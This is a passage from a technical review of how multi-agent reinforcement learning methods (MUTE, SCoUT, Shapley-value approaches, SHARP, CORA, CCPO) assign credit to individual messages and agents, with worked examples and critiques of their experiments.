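*J*(π\*) and *J*(π) are the expected returns before and after pruning. ε is the largest change in the team's Q-values, *k* is the number of suppressed messages, λ here is the threshold itself, and δ is the estimator's largest error. The last term adds up the squared lengths of the suppressed messages, and *L* caps how sharply the team's value can curve as messages change. The limit on the change in return offers little practical reassurance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of ε measured in the two traffic tasks make the first term alone 80 to 92, as much as the penalty for eight or nine collisions. The proof also assumes that value varies smoothly with the messages, but a small change in a message can make the agent reading it switch to a different action,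 which makes the value jump.

### Communication saved and return kept

Zuo and colleagues tested MUTE on ten tasks, with five runs each. Training took 2 million steps for the original team, 0.5 million for the estimator and 1.5 million for unlearning. The final teams sent 1 to 10 per cent of their messages on nine tasks and 23 per cent on the tenth.

Experiments on three tasks also compared MUTE with ordinary training for the full 4 million steps and with a gate that learns from the reward minus a penalty for communicating. In Hallway, four agents must reach the ends of corridors of different lengths at the same time, and each sees only its own position. The other two tasks are StarCraft battles in which an unarmed scout, the overseer, assists either ten exploding banelings or two roaches. The table gives percentages.

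| Task | MUTE: wins | MUTE: messages sent | Ordinary training: wins | Ordinary training: messages sent | Gate with penalty: wins | Gate with penalty: messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 97 ± 9 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 |
| Banelings | 77 ± 2 | 6 | 87 ± 2 | 97 | 67 ± 28 | 26 |
| Roaches | 81 ± 3 | 23 | 86 ± 1 | 98 | 83 | 34 |

MUTE reduced communication the most in all three tasks, but it lost some return. Its win rate was 10 percentage points lower than with full communication against the banelings and 5 points lower against the roaches. Some of this gap may come from training rather than pruning, because MUTE's agents learned from rewards for only half as many steps. The penalised gate sent more messages than MUTE but won about as often in Hallway and against the roaches. A gate without a penalty still sent at least 93 per cent of messages. *When to Communicate* (2026)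 also reports that gates that learn only from rewards communicate erratically during training.

The ablations suggest that both the estimator and the anchoring loss matter. When Zuo and colleagues removed the same share of messages as MUTE but chose them at random, the win rate in the baneling task fell from about 80 per cent to about 50, so the estimator's ranking is informative about which messages help. Without the anchoring loss, the win rate on MMM2, a large StarCraft map, fell from about 95 per cent to below 30.

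The threshold λ had less consistent effects. Doubling it stopped all communication in the baneling task and cut the win rate from 74 to 39 per cent. But reducing it to 0.1 in Hallway, which let the agents send 38 per cent of messages instead of 3, also cut the win rate, from 100 to 65 ± 31 per cent. If pruning only removed information, lowering the threshold should not have reduced the win rate. The unlearning process seems to be unstable in this task.

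Zuo and colleagues also dropped messages at random after training. MUTE had the best average win rate across dropout levels on all ten tasks, which they take as evidence that it had kept the right messages. But on MMM2, its teams still won about 90 per cent of games with 80 per cent of messages dropped. If the messages MUTE kept had been essential on that task, losing most of them should have done more damage. The result is better evidence that the receiving agents had learned to manage without messages.

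### Errors in the value of silence

Relative thresholds give some protection against a critic that misestimates the value of silence. If the critic overestimates it by 3 in every situation, all the credits fall by 3, and so does their average. ATOC's rescaled labels, the quota and MUTE's default threshold would still lead to the same decisions, but a gate that compares credit with zero or another fixed value would not. The drawback is that a relative threshold can't detect when every message is worth sending, or when none is.

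Errors that differ between messages still change the decisions, and MUTE does not measure them. Zuo and colleagues report that the estimator's training loss stayed between 0.06 and 0.52, and that unlearning changed the team's Q-values by less than 0.5. Both figures measure agreement with the original critic, so neither would reveal whether that critic had misjudged what happens after a message is masked. The win rates after pruning indirectly show that such errors were not disastrous overall, but they can't show whether the credit for any particular message was right.

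Such errors are likely because MUTE trains the original team and its critic with all messages present. Masking a message therefore gives its readers an unfamiliar null message. This can confuse them, which inflates the credit, and can lead them to joint actions that the critic has rarely seen. Mao and colleagues also train the actors and the critic with every gate open, so their labels have the same weakness.

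The estimator has a similar problem later in unlearning. It learns to estimate each message's value when only that message is missing, and MUTE does not retrain it as messages are removed. By the end, more than 90 per cent of messages may be gone, so the estimator has to value the rest using inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Training on masked inputs reduces this problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that language classifiers handled inputs with missing words much better after training on such inputs. In multi-agent training, *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) randomly replaces whole messages with zeros, and does the same to the teammates' observations that a centralised critic receives. ATOC trains its critic on experience both with and without communication. *Wireless Communication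 Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes sending or staying silent part of each agent's action, so agents try both during random exploration. MUTE could use message dropout before it estimates any credits, but its published training procedure does not.

### Readers that depend on messages

Even an accurate critic measures only how much the current listeners would lose without the message, and listeners trained in silence might have learned to need it less. Suppose again that the prize is behind the left door in 60 per cent of games, and that the speaker always names the correct door, so the team earns 10 with messages. A listener that has always had messages may toss a coin when it hears nothing, earning 6 on average. A listener trained in silence would always open the left door and earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The message therefore adds 4 to what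 the first listener earns in silence, but only 3.2 to what the second earns. With a penalty of 3.5 per message, a gate would keep the channel open for a net reward of 6.5, although retraining the listener to work without messages would earn 6.8.

Jiang and Lu tested this by switching off ATOC's channel after training and comparing the agents with others trained without one. In a navigation task with 50 agents, the silenced agents earned a lower average reward (−0.22 compared with −0.14). They reached more landmarks but collided more often. In a task where 50 agents push a heavy ball, the silenced agents did much better, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.50. Jiang and Lu suggest that communication had made training more stable and helped agents learn to anticipate one another. Training with messages can therefore leave agents better or worse at working without them. Mao and colleagues did not train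 routers without messages, so the 59 per cent loss after removing every message may overstate the value of communication.

MUTE partly solves this problem because its listeners keep learning as the messages shrink. If the frozen listener still hears the speaker, it values the left door at 10 in 60 per cent of games and at 2 in the rest. A listener that learns to match these values without hearing any messages will settle on 6.8 for the left door and 5.2 for the right, and so will always open the left. But the frozen values are estimates for games in which messages keep arriving at later steps. A listener that copies them may therefore assign no value to gathering information for itself, and the unlearning phase has no reward signal to correct this.

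Zuo and colleagues' closest comparison between MUTE and a system without messages is with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. On a StarCraft map called Corridor, MAPPO won 77 per cent of games, while MUTE won 73 per cent and sent about 1 per cent of its messages. They did not train MUTE's own architecture without messages, which would have shown how much the remaining messages add.

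## SCoUT: removing one message from a recipient's mailbox

SCoUT (Scalable Communication via Utility-guided Temporal grouping) computes leave-one-out credit throughout training and uses it to teach agents when to send a message, whereas MUTE estimates the value of messages only after a team has learned to coordinate. Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues introduced SCoUT in a March 2026 paper of the same name and used it to train teams of up to 100 agents. In teams that large, agents also have to learn whom to address.

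### One message, one recipient

At each step, every agent chooses a physical action, decides whether to send a message and, if so, picks one agent to receive it. In a team of 100, each agent has 101 communication options, counting silence. The message is a list of 96 numbers that the agent's network computes from its observations and memory. The agent doesn't choose this content from a set of alternatives, so the credits below apply only to whether it sends a message and to whom. The network learns the content through gradients of the training losses.

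Messages arrive one step later. A recipient may get several at once, so its mailbox combines them into a single list of the same length:

*M* = Σₖ *w*ₖ *x*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the message from sender *k*. The weights *w*ₖ add up to one, and a message gets more weight the better it matches the recipient's own message. An empty mailbox contains only zeros.

During training, SCoUT also sorts the agents into groups every ten steps and makes them more likely to address others in similar groups. This preference is mild, since more than half of all messages still went to other groups. The groups also simplify the critic for physical actions, which predicts one value per group instead of one per agent.

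### The mailbox without one message

To judge sender *i*'s message, SCoUT removes it and scales up the other weights so that they again add up to one:

*M*₋ᵢ = Σ *w*ₖ *x*ₖ / (1 − *w*ᵢ), summing over every sender *k* except *i*

The send advantage is the difference this makes to a second critic, the message critic:

*A*ᵢ = *V*(*s*′, *M*) − *V*(*s*′, *M*₋ᵢ)

*V* predicts return from the next state *s*′ and the recipient's features, which include its mailbox.

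In this simplified example with invented weights and values, agents A, B and C each send the listener at the two doors a single number, 1 for "left" or −1 for "right". A and B correctly say "left", C wrongly says "right", and their messages have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the listener opens the left door with probability (1 + *M*)/2. The expected return is then 6 + 4*M*, which is 6 for an empty mailbox.

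| Message removed | Remaining weights | Mailbox | Expected return | Credit for the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A 0.6, B 0.2, C 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 | – |
| A ("left") | B 0.5, C 0.5 | 0 | 6.0 | +2.4 |
| B ("left") | A 0.75, C 0.25 | 0.5 | 8.0 | +0.4 |
| C ("right") | A 0.75, B 0.25 | 1 | 10.0 | −1.6 |

A little algebra shows where these credits come from:

*M* − *M*₋ᵢ = *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *M*₋ᵢ)

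Removing a message changes the mailbox in proportion to the message's weight and its distance from the average of the others. B gets much less credit than A for the same message because B's has a lower weight and A's already brings the mailbox close to "left". If C also said "left", the mailbox would be 1 whichever message SCoUT removed, so all three credits would be zero, even though the messages together raise the expected return from 6 to 10. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that removing one message at a time misses such interactions, which Shapley values are designed to handle.

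The mailbox calculation itself is exact. One sender's message doesn't affect how well the other messages match the recipient, so rescaling their weights gives the mailbox the recipient would have had if the sender had stayed silent. The calculation doesn't need a simulator or an extra run of the agents' policies.

SCoUT also largely avoids MUTE's problem of unfamiliar null messages, because empty and nearly empty mailboxes are common during training. If 100 agents each sent a message to a random teammate, about 37 per cent of mailboxes would be empty.

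### Credit for choosing the recipient

The send advantage doesn't measure whether another recipient would have made better use of the message, so the message critic has a second output, *U*ᵢⱼ, which estimates the value of a message from *i* to *j*. The recipient advantage is the estimate for the chosen recipient minus the unweighted average of the estimates for all possible recipients. If the estimates for three possible recipients were 8, 5 and 5, the credit for choosing the first would be +2.

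This comparison is less reliable than the send advantage. In a team of 100, the agent addresses one recipient, and the critic has to estimate what would have happened if it had addressed each of the others, much as COMA's critic has to estimate the value of actions the agent did not take.

Each recipient's features include its mailbox, and only the chosen recipient's mailbox contains the message, so the formula compares an agent that has received the message with agents that haven't. A true counterfactual would put the message in each mailbox in turn.

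### Bias and variance of the send advantage

The value without the message doesn't depend on whether the agent sends it, so subtracting that value adds no bias. The next state doesn't depend on that choice either, because the message arrives only after the team has made its moves.

A possible exception is the recipient's own decision to send at the next step, which is also one of its features. The recipient makes this decision after reading its mailbox, so if the calculation replaces the mailbox but keeps the decision, the subtracted value still contains part of the recipient's reaction to the message.

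The baseline is the value of silence, so a useful message keeps its credit even when the agent always sends it, unlike in COMA. Silence always gets zero credit, so an agent learns about sending only from the steps when it sends a message.

The choice of baseline also affects the variance. Let *p* be the probability of sending and Δ the amount the message adds to the expected return. With an accurate critic, the average change in the logit for sending is *p*(1 − *p*)Δ under either baseline. The variances are:

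Value of silence: *p*(1 − *p*)³ Δ²

COMA's policy average: *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)² Δ²

For a message worth 4:

| Probability of sending | Variance with value of silence | Variance with policy average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

SCoUT's baseline is the less noisy of the two when an agent sends messages more than two thirds of the time, and the noisier when it sends them less often.

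The send advantage also doesn't penalize use of the channel. Any message with positive credit becomes more likely, however small the benefit, so an agent with limited bandwidth would need a penalty like those in the previous section.

### Errors in the message critic

The baseline is valid and the mailbox is exact, so the remaining bias comes from the message critic. SCoUT trains this critic by one-step bootstrapping, so a message that helps pursuers surround a target 20 steps later gets credit only once the critic's predictions for the steps in between are accurate. Unlike MACC, SCoUT also has to relearn the value of a mailbox whenever recipients change how they respond.

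As in COMA, the subtraction cancels any error that the two values share. The remaining error may still be large compared with one message's effect on the return of a 100-agent team. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025), which also takes counterfactuals from a critic that predicts state values, warns that a stable critic may produce only small differences between these values. Its method rescales the differences at each step to strengthen the signal, but this also amplifies the errors.

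In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) measured such errors for physical actions. Eight simulated firefighting agents were trained with COMA-style critics. Moghaddasi then restored the simulator to saved moments, tried each of an agent's 20 possible actions, and replayed the episode from there to its end with the same random events for every action. Four critics' predictions explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variation in the team's return, but the credits they gave were 9 to 42 times as large as those measured in the replays.

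A constant factor would do little harm, because PPO rescales advantages. But for each critic, in 19 to 47 of 64 cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, and the critic still gave some more credit than others. Agents trained on this credit did no better than agents trained on the shared reward.

Vora and colleagues judged their critic by how well the team performed, so a similar error could have gone unnoticed. SCoUT is less vulnerable to such an error in one respect, because it uses counterfactual credit only for communication and trains physical actions with ordinary advantages.

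### Battle: 20 to 100 agents

In Battle, two equal teams fight on a grid for up to 200 steps, and the team with more survivors wins. The opponents followed a fixed policy trained with independent deep Q-learning (IDQN), in which each agent learns alone and sends no messages.

The main baseline was ExpoComm, introduced in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It sends messages along a preset pattern of links that lets information reach the whole team within a few steps. The pattern can change from step to step or stay fixed. The experimenters planned to train every method for 4 million steps at each team size. The table gives the percentage of games won, followed by the percentage of opponents eliminated.

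| Method | 20 v 20 | 64 v 64 | 81 v 81 | 100 v 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100 / 95 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| ExpoComm, changing links | 0 / 11 | 95 / 94 | 96 / 72 | 96 / 75 |
| ExpoComm, fixed links | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 60 / 57 | 65 / 36 |
| IDQN | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 |

SCoUT also eliminated half of the opponents faster, in 24 to 31 steps. ExpoComm with changing links took 59 to 101 steps at the sizes where it regularly eliminated half. CommFormer, which learns its communication links, won no games, but the experimenters stopped its training early because it was so slow, at about half of the planned steps with 81 agents and a third with 100.

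These results show that SCoUT can train large teams, but they reveal little about its counterfactual credit. SCoUT learns with PPO, while ExpoComm builds on IDQN in this task. The IDQN agents eliminated almost no opponents, even though those opponents were also trained with IDQN, so the agents had probably not learned to fight at all. A PPO team without messages would have shown how much of SCoUT's lead came from communication.

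ExpoComm's failure with 20 agents is also odd, since a smaller team should be easier to coordinate. In its original tests, it did best in most scenarios, including battles with 20, 42 and 64 agents. Those tests used maps about three times as large for the same number of agents and trained for 5 million steps, so ExpoComm may have needed further tuning for the new conditions.

### Pursuit: removing the counterfactual credit

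Pursuit is the more direct test. Pursuers on a grid each see a 7 × 7 area around themselves and have to catch evaders that move at random. To catch an evader, pursuers must occupy every open cell next to it, which can take up to four of them. The table gives the average percentage of evaders caught within 500 steps, with the standard deviation over 20 test episodes.

| Method | 20 pursuers | 40 pursuers | 60 pursuers | 80 pursuers | 100 pursuers |
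|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94 ± 10 | 93 ± 8 | 89 ± 5 | 90 ± 6 | 88 ± 5 |
| Without counterfactual credit | 72 ± 21 | 18 ± 20 | 28 ± 27 | 29 ± 13 | 58 ± 26 |
| Without grouping | 57 ± 18 | 10 ± 9 | 14 ± 6 | 37 ± 10 | 41 ± 10 |
| ExpoComm, changing links | 86 ± 14 | 58 ± 14 | 62 ± 12 | 72 ± 13 | 69 ± 10 |

Removing the counterfactual credit cut the catch rate from 93 to 18 per cent with 40 pursuers and from 88 to 58 per cent with 100. The drop therefore does not grow steadily with team size, although one would expect it to if credit assignment simply got harder in larger teams. The other two weaker methods also did worst with 40 pursuers and then partly recovered, so the task itself may be responsible. The number of pursuers per cell more than doubles between the smallest and the largest setting, which should make it easier for them to find one another.

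The version without counterfactual credit still sends messages, but it trains the communication decisions with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method in PPO. GAE sums temporal-difference errors over the following steps, giving less weight to later ones. An agent's decision to send therefore gets the same kind of credit as its physical action, which includes the effects of everything that it and its teammates did at about the same time.

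The ablation therefore compares separate credit for communication with almost no separation. It also removes the send and recipient advantages together, so it can't show how much the leave-one-out mailbox contributes alone. A version that kept the message critic but replaced the value of silence with a policy average would test this contribution more directly.

The Pursuit experiments also did not include a team without a communication channel. Badly trained messages may have been worse than none, so the 18 per cent could partly reflect recipients being confused by them. Removing the grouping also changes two things at once, because it removes the group-based critic as well.

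### How many training runs

The 20 "evaluation seeds" behind each result are 20 test episodes played by a trained policy, not 20 separately trained policies. Vora and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each method. However, every percentage of episodes they report for Pursuit, such as the share in which the team caught half of the evaders, is a multiple of five. Twenty episodes can produce only multiples of five, whereas two policies with 20 episodes each would almost certainly have produced some values in between. Each Pursuit result therefore very probably comes from a single training run. The training curves for Battle show a band for variation across seeds, so some methods there may have been trained more than once.

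The standard deviations in the table therefore measure variation across a policy's test episodes and leave out variation across training runs, which can be much larger. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, recommends at least five training runs and found that 38 of 66 papers did not discuss multiple runs. Even three runs may give a misleading estimate of the variation. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 runs than with 3, because the first three happened to produce similar results. ExpoComm's original experiments used five training runs.

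The ablation is still fairly strong evidence, because the version without counterfactual credit did worse at all five team sizes. If we treat the sizes as five independent repeats, the average loss is 50 ± 28 percentage points. Separate credit for communication very probably helped a lot in this task, but much of the 75-point drop with 40 pursuers could come from one bad run.

More runs would have been feasible at that size. A sweep over 16 combinations of group number and regrouping interval took about four days with 40 pursuers, or six hours per run if the runs were sequential. The *SCoUT* code lets users turn off the counterfactual advantages, so other researchers could repeat this comparison, but it does not include the scripts for the rival methods.

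## Shapley values for messages that duplicate or complete each other

Leave-one-out credit can mislead when the value of one message depends on the others. In SCoUT's mailbox, three "left" messages together raised the expected return from 6 to 10, yet each received zero credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, addresses this by averaging a message's effect over every combination of the other messages.

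### Duplicates and complements

Suppose a listener earns the team a reward of 1 by opening a safe, and two speakers each send a message about the code. If both speakers know the whole code, either message is enough. Removing one does not change the reward because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out credit of 0.

If each speaker knows only half the code, the listener needs both messages. Removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets a credit of 1. The two credits add up to 2, although the team earned only 1.

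Both results can lead a gate to the wrong decision. If it drops every message with zero credit, it drops both duplicates and loses the reward, which is why Zuo and colleagues rely on MUTE's second loss to keep one of them. When each message carries half a code, the gate can instead send messages it should drop. At a penalty of 0.6 per message, each message seems worth sending because its credit is 1, but the two penalties total 1.2, more than the reward of 1 that the pair earns.

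Leave-one-out credit also falls to zero for whole agents when every agent in a team of language models has an identical clone, according to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

### Averaging over orders of arrival

If the messages arrived one at a time, each could get credit for the value it added on arrival. A message's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of arrival.

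| | Credit if it arrives first | Credit if it arrives second | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either message is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Both messages are needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Leave-one-out credit is the credit for arriving last. With *n* messages, the Shapley value of message *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ]

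*C* ranges over the groups of messages, or coalitions, that do not include *i*. |*C*| is the number of messages in the coalition, and *v*(*C*) is the value when only those messages arrive. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the messages in *C* arrive before *i*.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the value with all the messages and the value with none. Interchangeable messages get equal credit, and a message that never changes the value gets zero. If the reward is the sum of two parts, each message's credit is the sum of its credits for those parts. The Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties, as *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

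The difference also shows in the original mailbox example, where A and B correctly said "left", C wrongly said "right", and A's message had the most weight:

| Message | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A ("left") | +2.4 | +3.13 |
| B ("left") | +0.4 | +2.13 |
| C ("right") | −1.6 | −2.87 |
| Sum | +1.2 | +2.4 |

The three messages raised the expected return from 6 to 8.4, and only the Shapley values add up to this increase of 2.4. B's credit rises the most because B's message would be very useful if A's were missing.

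The drawback is that exact Shapley values require evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of *n* messages, while leave-one-out credit requires evaluating only *n* + 1. Ten messages have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have over a billion.

Most methods therefore draw a few coalitions at random and average the results. Sampling adds no bias if every coalition size is equally likely, but it adds variance. For either pair of messages about the safe, each draw gives a message a credit of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average of two draws has a standard deviation of 0.35.

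### Estimating the value of missing messages

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Communication via Shapley Message Value*, credit each teammate's message to one listener. They define the value of a coalition of messages as

*v*(*C*) = *k*(*s*) [*Q*(*s*, *u*_C) − *Q*(*s*, *u*₀)]

Here *u*_C is the action the listener would choose after receiving only the messages in *C*, and *u*₀ is the action it would choose after receiving none. *Q* is the listener's term, and *k* is that term's weight, in a critic that adds up one term per agent, as DOP's does.

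This critic takes the state and the listener's action as input, but not the messages, so a missing message doesn't leave a gap in its input. Xue and colleagues drop messages at random during training so that the listener learns to act when some are missing. Like DOP's critic, though, this one can't represent the value of a message that helps only if two listeners act on it together.

The method samples just two coalitions for each message. It then trains a selector network to predict the Shapley values from the listener's own observation, which averages out much of the sampling noise. During execution, each listener requests messages only from teammates with a positive predicted value.

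Xue and colleagues tested the selector in a grid world where each listener had to reach its own speaker. Each listener could see only its own identifying number, while each speaker knew its own position relative to every listener, so only one message was useful to each listener. With two to five pairs, listeners learned to request close to the ideal share of messages (a quarter with four pairs) and did better than listeners that received every message. Drawing four or six coalitions instead of two made learning only slightly faster.

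On three StarCraft maps, the method beat the other communication methods. But QMIX, in which agents send no messages, did better on the one map where agents could already see most of what they needed. Xue and colleagues warn that the credits depend heavily on the critic's accuracy.

They call the messages that the selector removes redundant, but in the grid world these messages were irrelevant. A message from the wrong speaker would be useless even if it were the only one. True duplicates have positive Shapley values, so an accurate selector would request them all. This may partly explain why the method still sent 40 to 60 per cent of messages on the MMM2 map in MUTE's experiments, while MUTE sent under 5 per cent. But the methods also use different thresholds, zero for the selector and the average value for MUTE.

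An earlier method, from Li, Kuang and colleagues' *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), applies the Shapley value to physical actions. It represents an absent agent by replacing its action with zeros in the critic's input. It samples five coalitions per agent at each step and trains each agent to predict the credit for its actions.

The critic learns only from complete teams, but computing Shapley values often means evaluating teams with several agents missing, so unfamiliar null inputs are a worse problem than with leave-one-out credit. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the unstable training of existing Shapley methods to the large number of coalition values they have to learn.

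Li and colleagues' agents won more battles than the other methods on two hard StarCraft maps. They won 90 per cent on 3s5z, where the next best method won 80, and 20 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where no other method won more than 5. On 1c3s5z they won only 60 per cent, compared with 90 for QMIX. Li and colleagues suggest that coordination matters less on that map because every agent mainly needs to attack the enemy's most dangerous unit first.

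They also compared Shapley values with plain leave-one-out credit, but only on three easier maps. The Shapley values improved results on two of them and made training more consistent, but gave no advantage on the third. The large gains on the hard maps could therefore come from other parts of the algorithm.

### SHARP's leave-one-out approximation

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy) trains a team in which one language model plays both a planner and the workers that search the web or run code for it. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents the Shapley formula, but SHARP's algorithm doesn't sample coalitions. It hides one worker's contribution at a time and calculates

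credit = *R*(full rollout) − *R*(rollout with that worker masked)

SHARP uses leave-one-out credit, where *R* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two workers who both found the answer would each get 0, and two who each found an essential half would each get 1. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so it would also get 0 for the duplicates. SHARP adds these credits to the shared team reward, so duplicate workers still receive some signal.

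In one example, a worker's web search led the planner to the correct answer of 92 per cent. When the search result was masked, the planner relied on memory and answered 85, so the worker received a credit of 1. In another, a worker reported that no formal party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 because such parties didn't yet exist. This worker was classed as harmful, presumably because the answer key named a party, and the credit is unreliable when the key is wrong.

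SHARP averaged 32.6 per cent on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a similar method that gives every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the score was 47.0 without the extra credit, 47.6 when only the planner received it, 48.0 when only the workers did, and 50.8 when both did. The test set had 200 questions, so the full gain is about eight questions. The extra evaluations almost doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9 per cent fewer tokens per question.

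After training, 13 per cent of worker calls had positive credit and 4 per cent had negative. *Who Deserves the Reward?* concludes that much of the remaining work could be redundant or neutral. But a leave-one-out test can't distinguish a useless call from one of two calls that found the same essential fact, so these figures don't show how many calls the team could drop together.

### Guaranteeing each coalition a share

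The core is another way to divide a total. It requires the credits to add up to the total and every coalition to receive at least the value it could achieve by itself. When both halves of the code are needed, each message alone is worth 0, so the core contains every split of the reward in which neither credit is negative. When either message is enough, each is worth 1 alone. The credits would then have to add up to at least 2, but the reward is only 1, so the core is empty.

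*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting each coalition's total credit fall short of its value by up to ε. Its method, CORA, chooses credits to keep ε small, with a mild penalty for unequal shares. In the safe example, CORA would give each message ½ whether the messages duplicate or complete each other, with ε equal to ½ for the duplicates.

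CORA credits physical actions. A coalition's value is the expected return when its members keep the actions they took and the other agents follow their usual policies, minus the team's usual expected return. Every agent still acts, so the critic doesn't need an artificial null action to represent absent agents. The critic may still overestimate action combinations that are rare in its training data, so CORA trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

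An example from Ji and colleagues shows how this differs from the Shapley value. Two agents' actions would raise the return by 5 if a third agent behaved as usual, but the third agent's action turns the gain into a loss of 2. A shared advantage would discourage all three. Ji and colleagues give a possible allocation of +1 for each member of the pair and −4 for the third agent. The Shapley values here are about +0.2 and −0.3 for the pair and −1.8 for the third agent, so overall they don't encourage the pair's promising combination.

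Most of the experiments sampled about half of all coalitions, a number that still grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a test with five agents, though, CORA remained competitive with only 10 of the 30 coalitions. On five StarCraft maps, CORA learned faster and won more often than MAPPO and HAPPO. Those two methods give every agent the same advantage, so the comparison supports giving each agent separate credit but doesn't show that the core works better than the Shapley value.

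### Judging a change or sharing a total

A policy gradient depends on how changing one agent's behaviour would affect the team's reward if the other agents kept behaving as they do now. Leave-one-out credit measures this correctly. Suppose the two speakers who know the whole code send their messages with probabilities *p* and *q*. The expected reward is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so increasing *p* raises it at a rate of 1 − *q*, which is also the first speaker's average leave-one-out credit when it sends. If the other speaker always sends, this credit is zero because a second copy adds nothing to the expected reward.

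The first speaker's Shapley value is ½ when the other message is present and 1 when it is not, for an average of 1 − *q*/2. A policy gradient that used this value would therefore encourage the speaker to send even when the other always does. With a penalty of 0.2 per message, both speakers would end up sending every time, for a net reward of 0.6, compared with 0.8 if only one sent.

When two agents send duplicate messages, training on leave-one-out credit can still keep one of them sending. As one sends less often, the other's credit rises, so small updates can settle on a single sender if the credits are recalculated along the way. The risk of losing both messages comes from removing many messages at once based on credits calculated while all of them were present.

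Shapley values can work better than leave-one-out credit when messages are complementary. At a penalty of 0.6 each, two speakers who always send their halves of the code have a net reward of −0.2, but neither can gain by stopping alone. Both would keep sending under leave-one-out credit, whereas both would stop under Shapley values, because each speaker's value of ½ is less than its penalty. Comparing Shapley values with penalties doesn't always work, though. If the penalties were 0.1 and 0.7, the pair would be worth sending, but the second speaker's Shapley value would be less than its penalty. Choosing a set of messages reliably requires comparing the values of whole sets.

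Sharing a total makes more sense when the credits are payments. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to help self-interested language-model agents agree on how to divide what they earn together. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead divides a single agent's reward among its successive actions, and proves that the best policy stays the same. The agent still receives the whole reward, whereas dividing it among teammates would give each only a part.

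Shapley values also depend on coalitions that the team may never form. Much of B's credit in the mailbox comes from cases in which A says nothing. If A always speaks, those cases never arise, and the team can't check the critic's estimates for them against experience. They matter if the channel sometimes loses messages, because B's copy is then a backup.

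## CCPO: removing an agent from a team of language models

COMA and MACC compute their baselines by averaging over every message an agent could have sent. This is impossible when a message is a passage of text. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, so no critic can have an output for each. Methods for teams of language models therefore compare a message with a few sampled alternatives or with no message at all.

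CCPO, introduced in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), compares an agent's message with no message. It is designed to discourage free-riding. When every agent receives the same score for the final answer, an agent that writes padding receives full reward whenever its teammate solves the problem. In some pairings the second agent did better alone than with its teammate, yet a shared reward trains both as if they had contributed equally.

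### Running the Solver alone

The team has two members. A Thinker reads a maths problem and writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the final answer. For each training problem, CCPO runs the pair four times, with a new text from the Thinker each time. It also runs the Solver four times on the problem alone. An automatic checker scores every answer, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Thinker's credit in each run is

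Δ = *R*(Thinker and Solver) − *R*(Solver alone)

The credit is +1 if only the pair was right, −1 if only the lone Solver was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong.

The Solver can't be removed in the same way, because the team would then have no answer. Its reward is a weighted average of the team's score and the solo score, each first rescaled by its running mean and standard deviation. The weight on the team's score is

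*g* = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ/σ))

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's credits. If the Thinker adds nothing on average, *g* is 0.5. If it rescues one problem in five and never does harm, μ is 0.2, σ is 0.4 and *g* is only 0.62, so the solo score always keeps a large weight.

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score adds no bias to the Thinker's policy gradient, because the solo run doesn't use the Thinker's text. They also show that the subtraction reduces variance only if the solo score is closer than zero is to the optimal baseline described by Kuba and colleagues. Suppose scores are 0 or 1, the pair is right with probability *q*, the Solver alone is right with probability *p*, and the length of the Thinker's gradient is unrelated to the score. The mean square of the shared reward is then *q*, and that of Δ is *q* + *p* − 2*pq*. The second is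 smaller only if *q* is above one half, so subtracting a single solo run makes the plain update noisier on problems that the team usually fails.

### What normalisation leaves of the comparison

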